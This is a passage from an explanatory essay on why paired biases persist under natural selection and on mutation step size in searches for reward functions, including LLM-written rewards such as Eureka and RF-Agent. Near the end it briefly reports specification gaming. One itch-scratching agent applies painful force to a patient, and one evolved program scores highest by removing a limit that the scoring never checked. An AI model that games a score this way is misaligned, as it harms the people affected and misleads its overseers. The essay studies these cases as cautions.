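The obstacle disappears if mutations can correct the belief by degrees. Let k be the weight that the agent gives to the noise, so that its belief about refusing is k times the noise plus (1 − k) times the true value of 1/3. With the liking fixed at 1/3, its chance of success is

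1/2 + 2k/27 − 4k²/81

At k = 1 this is 0.5247, as before. Lowering k raises it to a peak of 0.528 at k = 3/4. At k = 1/2 it is back to 0.5247, and any further correction takes it below that. Selection would therefore favour a mutation that removed a tenth of the error and eliminate one that removed 60 per cent of it.

When k has fallen to 3/4, the old liking is too strong, because the best liking is now 1/6. Once the liking has weakened to that level, correcting the belief further is advantageous. The table shows an agent that changes one trait at a time, each time to the best value given the other trait.

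| Change | Weight on the noise, k | Liking, y | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1/3 | 0.5247 |
| Discount the noise | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.5278 |
| Weaken the liking | 3/4 | 1/6 | 0.5329 |
| Discount the noise | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.5451 |
| Weaken the liking | 1/4 | 1/24 | 0.5530 |

Fitness rises throughout each of these changes, so they could happen through mutations in much smaller steps. More rounds bring the agent as close to 5/9 as mutation allows. An agent whose belief can only be entirely wrong or entirely right stays at 0.5247 unless both traits change together.

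Real repairs could be gradual or require a large change all at once. An animal might easily evolve to pay slightly less attention to a misleading smell, because a nerve connection can weaken gradually. But replacing the smell with a better source of information may require a new connection that is useless until it is complete.

### How mating protects a second-best combination

In an asexual population, a rare mutant with both changes would pass them on together to its offspring, and with a 5.9 per cent advantage it would have about an 11 per cent chance of taking over the population. Waldman (1994), in *Systematic Errors and the Theory of Natural Selection*, showed that sexual inheritance can prevent such a takeover. A sexual population can remain at what Waldman calls a second-best adaptation, where each trait is the best available given the other, although a different pair would be better.

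The belief and the liking illustrate why. Suppose each animal carries one copy of each gene, the two genes are on different chromosomes, and couples have two surviving offspring on average. The first animal with both new versions has to mate with an ordinary one. Only a quarter of their offspring inherit both changes, so even with its 5.9 per cent advantage, the mutant leaves an average of 0.53 offspring like itself. Half of the offspring inherit exactly one change and do worse than either parent. The new combination therefore becomes rarer, even though it is the fittest in the population.

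The new combination can spread from rarity if the two genes lie close enough together that mating separates them in fewer than about 5.6 per cent of offspring. Like the old combination, it would also be safe once it was common, because most of its carriers' mates would have it too.

Waldman suggests that this may explain why people make systematic errors in many settings. Selection would have removed an isolated error, but it may preserve one that another inherited trait offsets. The argument requires gaps between the available versions of each trait. If the weight on the noise can take any value between 0 and 1, an agent with k = 1 and y = 1/3 is not at a second-best adaptation, because a small change in k alone would help it.

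### Kludges in an algorithm that keeps growing

In Waldman's model, the obstacle to a full repair comes from mating, so an asexual population would eventually produce and keep the right double mutation. In Ely's model, a repair could never happen even in an asexual population if the number of parts that must change together keeps growing.

van den Akker (2021), in *Excuse me [formal address] do you have time to discuss our Lord* quotes the central assumptions from Ely's working paper. The model represents an organism's decision-making as an algorithm, a set of computational steps allocated in a certain way. In each period, the organism becomes more complex with probability q, gaining two steps that the model places as well as possible given the existing ones. With probability 1 − q it gains no steps, but mutation can reallocate existing ones. Each gene mutates independently with probability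 μ, so mutation can affect none of the algorithm, a small part of it or all of it.

Selection in the model compares variants by how well they do now, so it cannot favour a clumsy new design for being easier to improve later. In the belief example, an agent with a correct belief and an outdated liking therefore loses to one with errors in both.

Ely shows that if μ is less than 1/6 and q is greater than zero, there is a positive probability that the organism never escapes its kludges and remains structurally inefficient in the long run, however many steps it acquires. New steps can still make it better at its task, but it remains worse than an organism that used the same number of steps well.

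Ely describes how one kludge leads to another. As a system becomes more complex, it faces a new problem that its inherited machinery doesn't suit, and a kludge patches over the mismatch. Because the patch makes sense only while the original flaw remains, it makes the system harder to fix, and the next problem requires either another patch or a complete redesign. Ely's examples include emperor penguins and Microsoft's Vista operating system.

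### Why large innovations do not guarantee a repair

Even if every possible redesign has some chance of occurring in each generation, the right one may never occur if its chance shrinks fast enough. A repair with a constant one in ten chance per generation is certain to happen eventually. But if the chance starts at one in ten and halves every generation, the chances over all generations add up to only one in five, so the organism has at least an 80 per cent chance of never being repaired.

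Growing complexity can shrink the chance in this way. As a simplified example, suppose that a repair requires at least a sixth of all the steps to change in the same generation, and that each step changes with probability 0.05.

| Steps in the algorithm | Steps that change on average | Steps that must change | Chance that enough change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | 2 | 12% |
| 60 | 3 | 10 | 1 in about 1,350 |
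| 120 | 6 | 20 | 1 in about 450,000 |

These figures understate the difficulty, since the steps would also have to change in the right way. Mutations become larger as the algorithm grows. An algorithm with 12,000 steps would change about 600 of them in a typical generation, which is enormous by its ancestors' standards, but a full repair would require changing 2,000. Arbitrarily large innovations can therefore occur infinitely often without any of them changing a large enough fraction of the algorithm.

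The conclusion depends heavily on continued growth. If q were zero, the algorithm would keep the same number of steps, so the chance of a complete redesign would stay constant and the repair would eventually happen, though perhaps only after an extremely long time. A high mutation rate could also help, because in the illustration a typical generation would change enough steps if μ were above one sixth, but such a rate would disrupt good designs as often as bad ones.

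The structure of the algorithm matters as much as its size. Suppose the flaw is in a self-contained part, and reallocating three particular steps would fix it no matter how many others the organism had. With μ at 0.05, all three change together about once in 8,000 generations without growth, and further growth elsewhere would not make this rarer. The organism gets stuck only if later steps come to depend on the flaw, so that the repair grows with the organism. Placing each new pair of steps in the best way given the old ones tends to create this dependence, because the best addition to a flawed design often works around the flaw.

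Ely's theorem shows that permanent inefficiency has a positive probability, but that probability could be very small. The process includes mutations of every size, and large ones fail too, so the theorem is not an argument against small steps in particular.

### The endowment effect and the winner's curse

Two human biases may offset each other in trade. The endowment effect is people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. The winner's curse comes from failing to consider why the other side is willing to trade. A seller may know that a horse is lame, and a buyer who forgets this will pay too much. Economists call the strength of this failure cursedness.

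Frenkel, Heller and Teper (2017), in *The Endowment Effect as Blessing*, argue that the two biases evolved together through barter. In their model, two traders each own one good and know its value but not the value of the other's. Each good is worth α times as much to the other trader as to its owner, where α is at least 1. Both traders know α, which varies between encounters and measures how favourable conditions are for trade. They exchange goods only if both agree, and neither can observe the other's biases.

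An example with invented numbers shows how the biases cancel out. Suppose goods are worth between 1 and 3 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and α is 1.2. Rational traders will offer any good worth up to 1.5. The goods on offer are then worth an average of 1.25 to their owners and 1.5 to recipients, so a trader whose good is worth exactly 1.5 is indifferent between trading and keeping it.

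A fully cursed trader ignores that people keep their best goods. It expects an average good, worth 2 to its owner and 2.4 to itself, so it offers anything worth up to 2.4. It may then give up something worth 2.3 for something worth 1.5 on average. But if it also overvalues its own possessions, so that a good worth 1.5 feels worth 2.4, it offers only goods worth up to 1.5, as a rational trader would.

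Against rational partners, a rational trader and a trader with both biases each gain an average of about 0.016 per encounter. A trader with only cursedness loses 0.035, and one with only the endowment effect refuses every exchange and gains nothing. As with the noisy belief and the liking, a trader with both biases does worse after losing just one of them.

The match is exact at every value of α only if the endowment effect has a particular shape. In this example, a fully cursed trader would have to value a good worth 1 at twice its real worth, but a good worth 3 correctly. A trader who overvalued everything by 60 per cent would behave rationally when α was 1.2 and trade too little when α was 1.35. The perfect shape would be unlikely to evolve, but Frenkel and colleagues show that the biases can persist for a long time even if they only partly compensate for each other.

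The set of perfectly compensated types, Γ, includes the rational type and a type for every level of cursedness, with more cursed types showing a stronger endowment effect. If barter alone determines fitness, a population is in equilibrium only when all its members belong to Γ. Everyone then trades as a rational agent would, and any type outside Γ does worse. Unlike in earlier models, selection does not remove these biases, because in equilibrium they do not change what anyone does.

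Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo suggested a similar pair of errors in 1993. They argued that excessive caution about risk partly cancels out people's tendency to consider decisions one at a time. Someone who judges each gamble in isolation overlooks that gains and losses tend to even out over many gambles.

### Slow drift towards rationality

People do more than barter, and biases that cancel out in trade may do harm elsewhere. Frenkel and colleagues therefore assume that agents spend a small share p of their encounters on other activities, in which any bias reduces fitness. This gives the rational type an advantage, and if offspring copy one parent, a few rational mutants are enough to make the whole population rational.

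The result changes when some offspring inherit each bias from a different individual, which Frenkel and colleagues call hybrid inheritance. A rational mutant in a biased population then has many offspring with only one of the two biases. These offspring trade badly, and as in Waldman's model, their losses can outweigh the advantage of having neither bias.

But Frenkel and colleagues let the strength of each bias vary almost continuously, so there is no second-best adaptation to stop at. They find that a population first moves close to Γ in a limited number of steps that does not depend on p. After that, each compensated type resists every mutant except one that is very similar and slightly less biased. The population moves towards rationality through a long series of these mutants, and the length of the series grows at least in proportion to 1/p.

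The pace is slow because only small mutations are favored. Suppose a mutation weakens one bias by a small amount d. This produces a first-order gain in other activities, proportional to p × d, and a second-order loss in barter, proportional to d², because the two biases become slightly mismatched. The mutation is beneficial overall only if d is smaller than some multiple of p. If other activities matter very little, the steps have to be tiny and the population needs a great many of them. The number is on the order of 100 when p is one in 100, and 10,000 when p is one in 10,000.

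The advantage of each step is smaller still. If d is proportional to p, the net gain is proportional to p², or about one part in 10,000 when p is one in 100. Frenkel and colleagues assume an infinitely large population, in which selection can act on any advantage. In a real population of a few thousand, chance would often outweigh a gain of this size, so the biases could last longer than the model predicts.

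The belief and the liking improved much faster because the liking compensated poorly for the noise, so there was a lot to gain from correcting the belief. Biases that offset each other almost perfectly are the hardest to remove, but they also do the least harm.

### Whether mating, change or learning can undo the combination

Mating breaks up such combinations only when parents differ. If everyone in a population has the same pair of biases, every child inherits both. Mating can then prevent a rival combination from spreading, though it might also have prevented the original one from becoming established. Frenkel and colleagues' model avoids this problem because the population reaches Γ one change at a time. For example, a cursed population first evolves a stronger endowment effect, which helps immediately.

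Changing conditions are a greater threat to the pair of errors. In the earlier example, mutation can only correct the agent's belief completely. If refusing becomes safer for many generations, and succeeds half the time instead of a third, an agent with the noisy belief and a liking of 1/3 succeeds 56.2 per cent of the time. A mutation that gives it an accurate belief about the new conditions raises this to 56.9 per cent, even with the old liking. The mutation can therefore spread, and selection can then remove the liking in small steps, which raises success to 62.5 per cent. If the old conditions return and the agent's belief adjusts to them, it succeeds 5/9 of the time and no longer needs the liking. A slight change in conditions would not be enough, because a complete correction would still do harm if the chance of success after refusing rose only to 0.35.

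Barter has become rare, so on this view the biases should now be disappearing. Frenkel and colleagues reply that people have used currency for too short a time, in evolutionary terms, to lose traits that helped their ancestors. They cite anthropological evidence that barter was by far the most common form of exchange in societies without writing, and experimental evidence that many biases are partly heritable. This makes it plausible that the biases have outlived their use, but it does not show that barter affected survival enough to shape them. The argument depends on barter mattering much more than the other activities in which the biases do harm.

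Learning could also correct a bias without any genetic change. In experiments, professional traders show no endowment effect for goods they hold only to sell. Frenkel and colleagues answer that making goods purely for trade is a modern practice, whereas members of a tribe also used the kinds of goods they traded. A shoemaker may never think of the shoes in the shop as possessions. This explanation reasonably reconciles the experiments with the theory, but traders may instead have learned to ignore the bias.

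Learning can run into the same obstacle as mutation. Suppose the agent with a liking of 1/3 gradually learns the truth about refusing, so that k falls steadily from 1 to 0 over its life. Its one decision is equally likely to come at any age. Its average chance of success is 0.5206, slightly lower than if it had learned nothing. If k falls only to 1/2, its chance is 0.5267, which is higher than if it had learned nothing. A population could therefore evolve a limited ability to learn, then a weaker liking, and then a better ability to learn.

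People who learn from others can also end up with mismatched habits. Frenkel and colleagues point out that their hybrid inheritance could describe someone who learns different skills from different mentors. An apprentice might learn from one trader to be suspicious of what others offer, and from another to value their own goods highly. Each lesson works well alongside the teacher's other habits, but an apprentice who combines these two would turn down most good exchanges.

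## Step size in computer searches for reward functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function sets these numbers and serves as the agent's utility function. The agent's designer has to choose this function, and since the early 1990s researchers have used computers to search for good ones. Unlike biologists, they can choose the size of each change to the function and rerun the whole search with a different size.

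### A search inside a search

The outer search generates a reward function, and an agent learns only from the rewards it gives. A separate score, which serves as fitness, measures how well the agent did. The outer search uses this score to select which reward functions to keep and vary. For example, a cleaning robot might get a reward for each piece of dust it picks up, while the score is how clean the room is at the end of the day.

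Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the optimal reward function for an agent as the one that maximises

E[F(h)]

where h is the history of the agent's life under that reward function, F(h) is the score of that history, and the average runs over all the environments the agent might face. The best reward function therefore depends on the agent as well as the task. An agent with unlimited time and perfect learning could simply take the score as its reward, but a limited one may do better with something else, much as an animal that knows little about nutrition does better with a taste for carrots.

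### Rewards that differ from the score

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, let populations of simulated agents evolve their own rewards. The agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network chose the agent's movements and changed with experience. The evaluation network stayed fixed throughout the agent's life and turned what the agent sensed into a single number for how good its situation was. If this number rose after a move, the agent became more likely to make that move again.

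In Ackley and Littman's simulation, agents inherited the evaluation network and the starting state of the action network. Agents that found enough food had more offspring, rather than being selected by a central score. Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution did better than populations with either alone.

The original study included no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt its simulated world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 time steps per run.

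| Population | Average survival in time steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Evolution added only 6 per cent to the survival of learning agents, and agents that evolved without learning did worse than agents that moved at random. The limit of 2,000 steps may have given evolution too little time. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo used the same mutation rate throughout, so their comparison shows the value of combining learning with evolution but not which mutation size works best.

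Singh and colleagues used a simpler world, a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The food and water were in different corners from one life to the next, so each agent had to learn where they were. An agent scored a point for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no points, but a thirsty agent could not eat.

They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Many did better than any reward based on the score alone. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so it penalized a hungry agent by 0.04 for also being thirsty, although thirst did not enter the score.

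Without a penalty for thirst, an agent has to learn through long experience that drinking makes eating possible. If the penalty is too large, the agent spends so much time drinking that it eats too little. The score peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties beat the best reward function that ignored thirst. If mutations typically shifted the penalty by 0.5, almost all of them would overshoot that range.

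In a second experiment, food was hidden in boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it just after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalised hunger slightly less when a box was half open. Agents with this reward function learned to open boxes before there was any food, while agents rewarded only for eating had to learn after it appeared.

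Both experiments show that a limited agent can benefit from rewards for things that do not count towards the score. Singh and colleagues tried every reward function on a fixed list instead of modifying one to get the next, so the experiments do not test step size.

### The one-fifth success rule

A search that moves step by step can set the size of its steps by how often its changes help. The steps are probably too small if nearly every change helps, and too large if almost none do. The German engineer Ingo Rechenberg proposed in 1973 that about one change in five should be an improvement, and *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) credits two other groups with finding the same rule independently.

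A common version multiplies the step size by a number F after each success and divides it by the fourth root of F after each failure. With F = 2, a success doubles the step and a failure shrinks it by about 16 per cent. One success and four failures leave it unchanged, so the step size stays steady when a fifth of the changes succeed.

*Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) explains that the figure of one fifth is a compromise between the best rates for two test landscapes. On the sphere, which is Fisher's landscape with its single round peak, progress with many traits is fastest when about 27 per cent of changes help. In a narrow corridor, the best rate is about 18 per cent. For the organism with 25 traits at a distance of one unit from the optimum, 27 per cent corresponds to a mutation length of roughly 0.24.

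As the search approaches a peak, steps of the same size become too large and succeed less often, so the rule shortens them. *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013) proves that on a broad class of landscapes with one peak, the remaining distance shrinks by a roughly constant percentage per attempt. Useful steps also get smaller along the way in Orr's adaptive walks, but here the algorithm changes the size of the steps it tries as well.

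The rule is much less useful when a search must cross a fitness valley. In the example of a liking with two fitness peaks, a search that settles at 0.1 needs a change of more than about 0.32 to reach higher fitness. Nearly all of its attempts fail, so the rule makes the steps smaller, which makes escape even less likely.

### When several changes have to happen together

Computer scientists study escapes of this kind with the jump benchmark. A candidate is a string of n bits, and its score rises with the number of ones until only m zeros are left. Strings with fewer zeros then score lower, except for the string of all ones, which scores highest. To reach it, the search has to flip all m remaining zeros at once and leave every other bit unchanged. The simplest algorithm stores one string, flips each bit with a certain probability, and accepts the new string unless it scores lower.

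The usual advice is to flip one bit on average. Doerr, Le and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Genetic Algorithms*, show that this takes about

e × n<sup>m</sup>

attempts, where e is about 2.718. Flipping m bits on average takes only about

(e/m)<sup>m</sup> × n<sup>m</sup>

attempts. But this choice requires knowing the width of the valley in advance, and even a small percentage error in the rate makes the search much slower when m is large.

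Their solution is heavy-tailed mutation, which usually makes small changes and occasionally very large ones. Before each attempt, the algorithm draws a number α between 1 and n/2, with probability proportional to α<sup>−β</sup>, and then flips α bits on average. The exponent β is greater than 1, so small values of α are the most common. For a valley of any width m, the expected time is at most on the order of m<sup>β−0.5</sup> times the expected time with the ideal rate.

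The table applies these definitions to a 100-bit string with β = 1.5 and gives the average number of attempts needed for the final improvement.

| Bits that must change together | One flip on average | Ideal rate for this jump | Heavy-tailed mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 270 | 460 |
| 4 | 262 million | 20 million | 66 million |
| 8 | 25,000 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 9 trillion |

When changing one bit is enough, a search with heavy-tailed mutation sizes takes about 1.7 times as long as one with small mutations. It is about 2,700 times faster when eight bits must change together. Fixing the average at eight flips per attempt would be a bad compromise, since correcting a single bit would then take about 48,000 attempts.

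In simulations with eight-bit jumps, Doerr and colleagues found that heavy-tailed mutation was at least 2,000 times faster at every string length they tried, from 20 to 150. The two algorithms they compared differed only in how many bits they tended to flip, so this was a direct test of step size.

Nine trillion attempts is still far too many if each one means training an agent. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) reports that, for a fixed jump size m, the search time with heavy tails still grows as n<sup>m</sup>, and that algorithms that combine parts of two candidates can do better. Doerr and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that, when traits vary continuously, long jumps help only if they stay within a few dimensions that contain good solutions, as Fisher's argument would predict.

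Another approach is to try larger changes only after small ones have failed for a long time. *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) combines this with heavy-tailed step sizes and proves that the combination can beat either method alone when there are several better solutions at the same distance. A long run of failures can mean that the steps are too large or that the search is stuck at a local optimum, and the success rate alone does not distinguish the two.

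### From numerical weights to reward programs

The simplest reward searches adjust numbers in a fixed formula, such as the penalty for thirst. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents inherit rewards for eating and moving, and their chances of dying or reproducing depend on their age and energy rather than on a central score. In a search like this, step size is how much the numbers change, and the one-fifth rule or a heavy-tailed distribution could set it. But changing the numbers can't add a term that the designers left out of the formula, such as one for thirst.

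Genetic programming removes this limit by mutating and recombining whole programs, so a mutation can change a number or replace a whole expression. Soon after Singh and colleagues published their experiments, researchers used a genetic programming system called PushGP to evolve reward programs for the world of hunger and thirst, with promising early results. Other researchers took the opposite approach and calculated how the score would change with each weight, so that they could make every adjustment in a direction that should raise the score.

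Later systems used language models to write reward programs. In Nvidia's Eureka (2023), GPT-4 read a description of the task and the environment's code, then wrote a batch of reward functions. Eureka trained an agent under each one, kept the best, and asked GPT-4 to improve it using a record of how each part of the reward had changed during training. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka reached the level of human experts in 83 per cent of 29 environments.

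*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka still relies on a performance score that people defined beforehand.

Eureka's successors mostly changed how the search chooses what to revise. REvolve keeps a population of reward functions and combines good ones. RF-Agent, which Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, describe, arranges all its attempts in a tree and decides which branch to extend by weighing past scores against how little the search has explored there. It has separate instructions for different kinds of change:

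- adjust the weights in a reward function
- add or remove a component
- combine components from several good reward functions
- reason from the history of one branch
- write something structurally different from earlier attempts

Gao and colleagues report that RF-Agent outperformed earlier methods, including Eureka and REvolve, on 17 tasks in which simulated robots walked or handled objects. Because RF-Agent differs from those methods in its tree search, its use of history and its instructions, the overall result does not show whether small or large edits led to the better performance.

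The same problem affects other recent systems. In *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, a single mutation instruction covers new components, weights and mathematical forms. *R^2E* (2026) gives several copies of the language model different roles instead of sampling repeatedly from the same prompt. *MLREF* (2026) reuses parts of earlier reward functions. It compares its method with Eureka and RF-Agent, giving RF-Agent 80 updates to match Eureka's training budget, but an edit of any size can reuse a useful part.

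### A comparison under equal conditions

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) is the most careful comparison so far. It introduces a benchmark called BIRD, rebuilds published methods from shared code, and gives them equal training budgets. The tasks include simulated walking, pressing buttons, and assisting a patient. REvolve was the strongest of six methods in three of the four groups of tasks, and none of the other five consistently beat the rest.

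The study also changed 30 design choices one at a time. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent that earned the most reward during training
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- choosing rewards by success at the task
- showing the model the previous four rounds

None of the four sets the size of an edit.

The researchers then built a better method in small steps. Starting from an existing method, RDA, they changed one design choice at a time and tested the results on four tasks. They stopped after 24 configurations, the last of which raised the average score by 0.21. The resulting method and a close variant took the top two places across all 21 tasks, and the ranking held when the researchers excluded the four tasks used in development. This is a good example of incremental improvement in search design, although the researchers did not compare it with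 a search that changed many choices at once.

Agents with high scores did not always do what people wanted. Two of the researchers watched recordings of simulated humanoids trained to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 agents achieved more than 75 per cent of the reference score, and all nine moved unnaturally. In another task, an agent scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A better search may find such solutions faster, because it selects for the score alone.

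### How an edit differs from a mutation

Genetic mutations occur regardless of what would help, but a language model can read the task and choose a change to suit it. If a robot reaches a button but never presses it, the model can increase the reward for pressing. It can also make several changes that only work together. On the jump benchmark, a proposer that knew which eight bits belonged together would need one attempt instead of trillions. A proposer that understood why a liking was offsetting a false belief could remove both at once and avoid getting locked in. Useful large mutations are improbable, but that is a much weaker objection to large edits when the proposer is informed.

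Even informed proposals vary widely in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one batch of eight reward functions that Eureka wrote for a button-pressing task. All eight ran without errors, but the success rates of the agents trained with them ranged from 0 to 89 per cent.

The amount of code that changes is also a poor measure of step size, because a reward program can become much longer without setting a different task. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which behaviour is best. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding certain bonuses does not change it either, such as a suitably discounted reward for moving closer to a goal with a matching penalty for moving away. These changes may still affect how quickly an agent learns.

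A tiny edit, however, can reverse an agent's behaviour. Suppose a robot can cross a puddle or take a detour of two extra steps. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, and the puddle carries a penalty w. A robot that has learned well crosses the puddle if w is below 0.2 and takes the detour if w is higher. Raising w from 0.19 to 0.21 therefore changes its route, but raising it from 0.21 to 5 has no effect. If the robot meets many puddles with detours of different lengths, its behaviour changes more gradually as w rises, just as the hitchhiker's did when prices varied.

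*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) gives a real example from a search for programs rather than reward functions. The programs decided which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. One edit deleted a few characters that limited how many items a program kept, so it kept everything. This program got the highest score, 95.6, because the scoring did not include a check that the memory had shrunk. After the researchers corrected the error, the best score in that run was 68.2.

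Small improvements also take many training runs to detect, because training the same agent twice can give different scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting an improvement of 0.1 with reasonable confidence takes about eight runs of each version, and detecting an improvement of 0.01 takes about 800. An outer search limited to 40 or 80 runs in total will miss most small gains, much as chance outweighs slight advantages in a small population.

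### Separating small edits from fresh proposals

The best score in a search can rise over several rounds even if revising a good reward function doesn't help. If a language model ignored all feedback and wrote eight unrelated reward functions in each round, the best score so far would still tend to rise. The second round would have a one in two chance of containing a new best, the third one in three, and the fifth one in five. Kauffman and Levin found the same slowdown for long jumps. To show that revision helps, researchers have to show that it beats this baseline with the same number of training runs.

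*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that extra rounds brought less and less improvement. It suggests that most reward programs are weighted sums and that later rounds mainly adjust their coefficients. If so, these searches begin with large, varied proposals and continue with small adjustments, even though the model is free to rewrite everything. But proposals written from scratch would also bring diminishing returns, so the slowdown does not show that the edits are too small.

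The search for memory programs provides some evidence that a search that uses local edits can get stuck. Researchers did four runs of 500 rounds each and tried to increase variety with larger populations, more separate groups and more random proposals. None reached a known family of programs built from different features. The runs varied the diversity of the search more than the size of the edits, so they do not show that larger edits would have succeeded.

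Some systems already have the controls a better test would need. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), a general program search, uses local edits and combinations of two programs as separate operations, and rejects proposals too similar to existing code. Researchers could compare RF-Agent using only its instruction to adjust weights with RF-Agent using only its instruction to write something different, giving both versions the same starting reward functions and number of training runs.

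*ELMER* (2026) comes closest to treating step size as a separate variable. It trains a language model to mutate programs with a requested strength. Its experiments compare a model that only sees words for different strengths with one that has learned from measurements of how much earlier mutations changed a program. This can show whether a language model can control the size of its steps. A similar experiment on rewards would have to measure how much the trained agent's behavior changes, since a change of 0.02 in the puddle penalty can matter more than a complete rewrite of the reward function.
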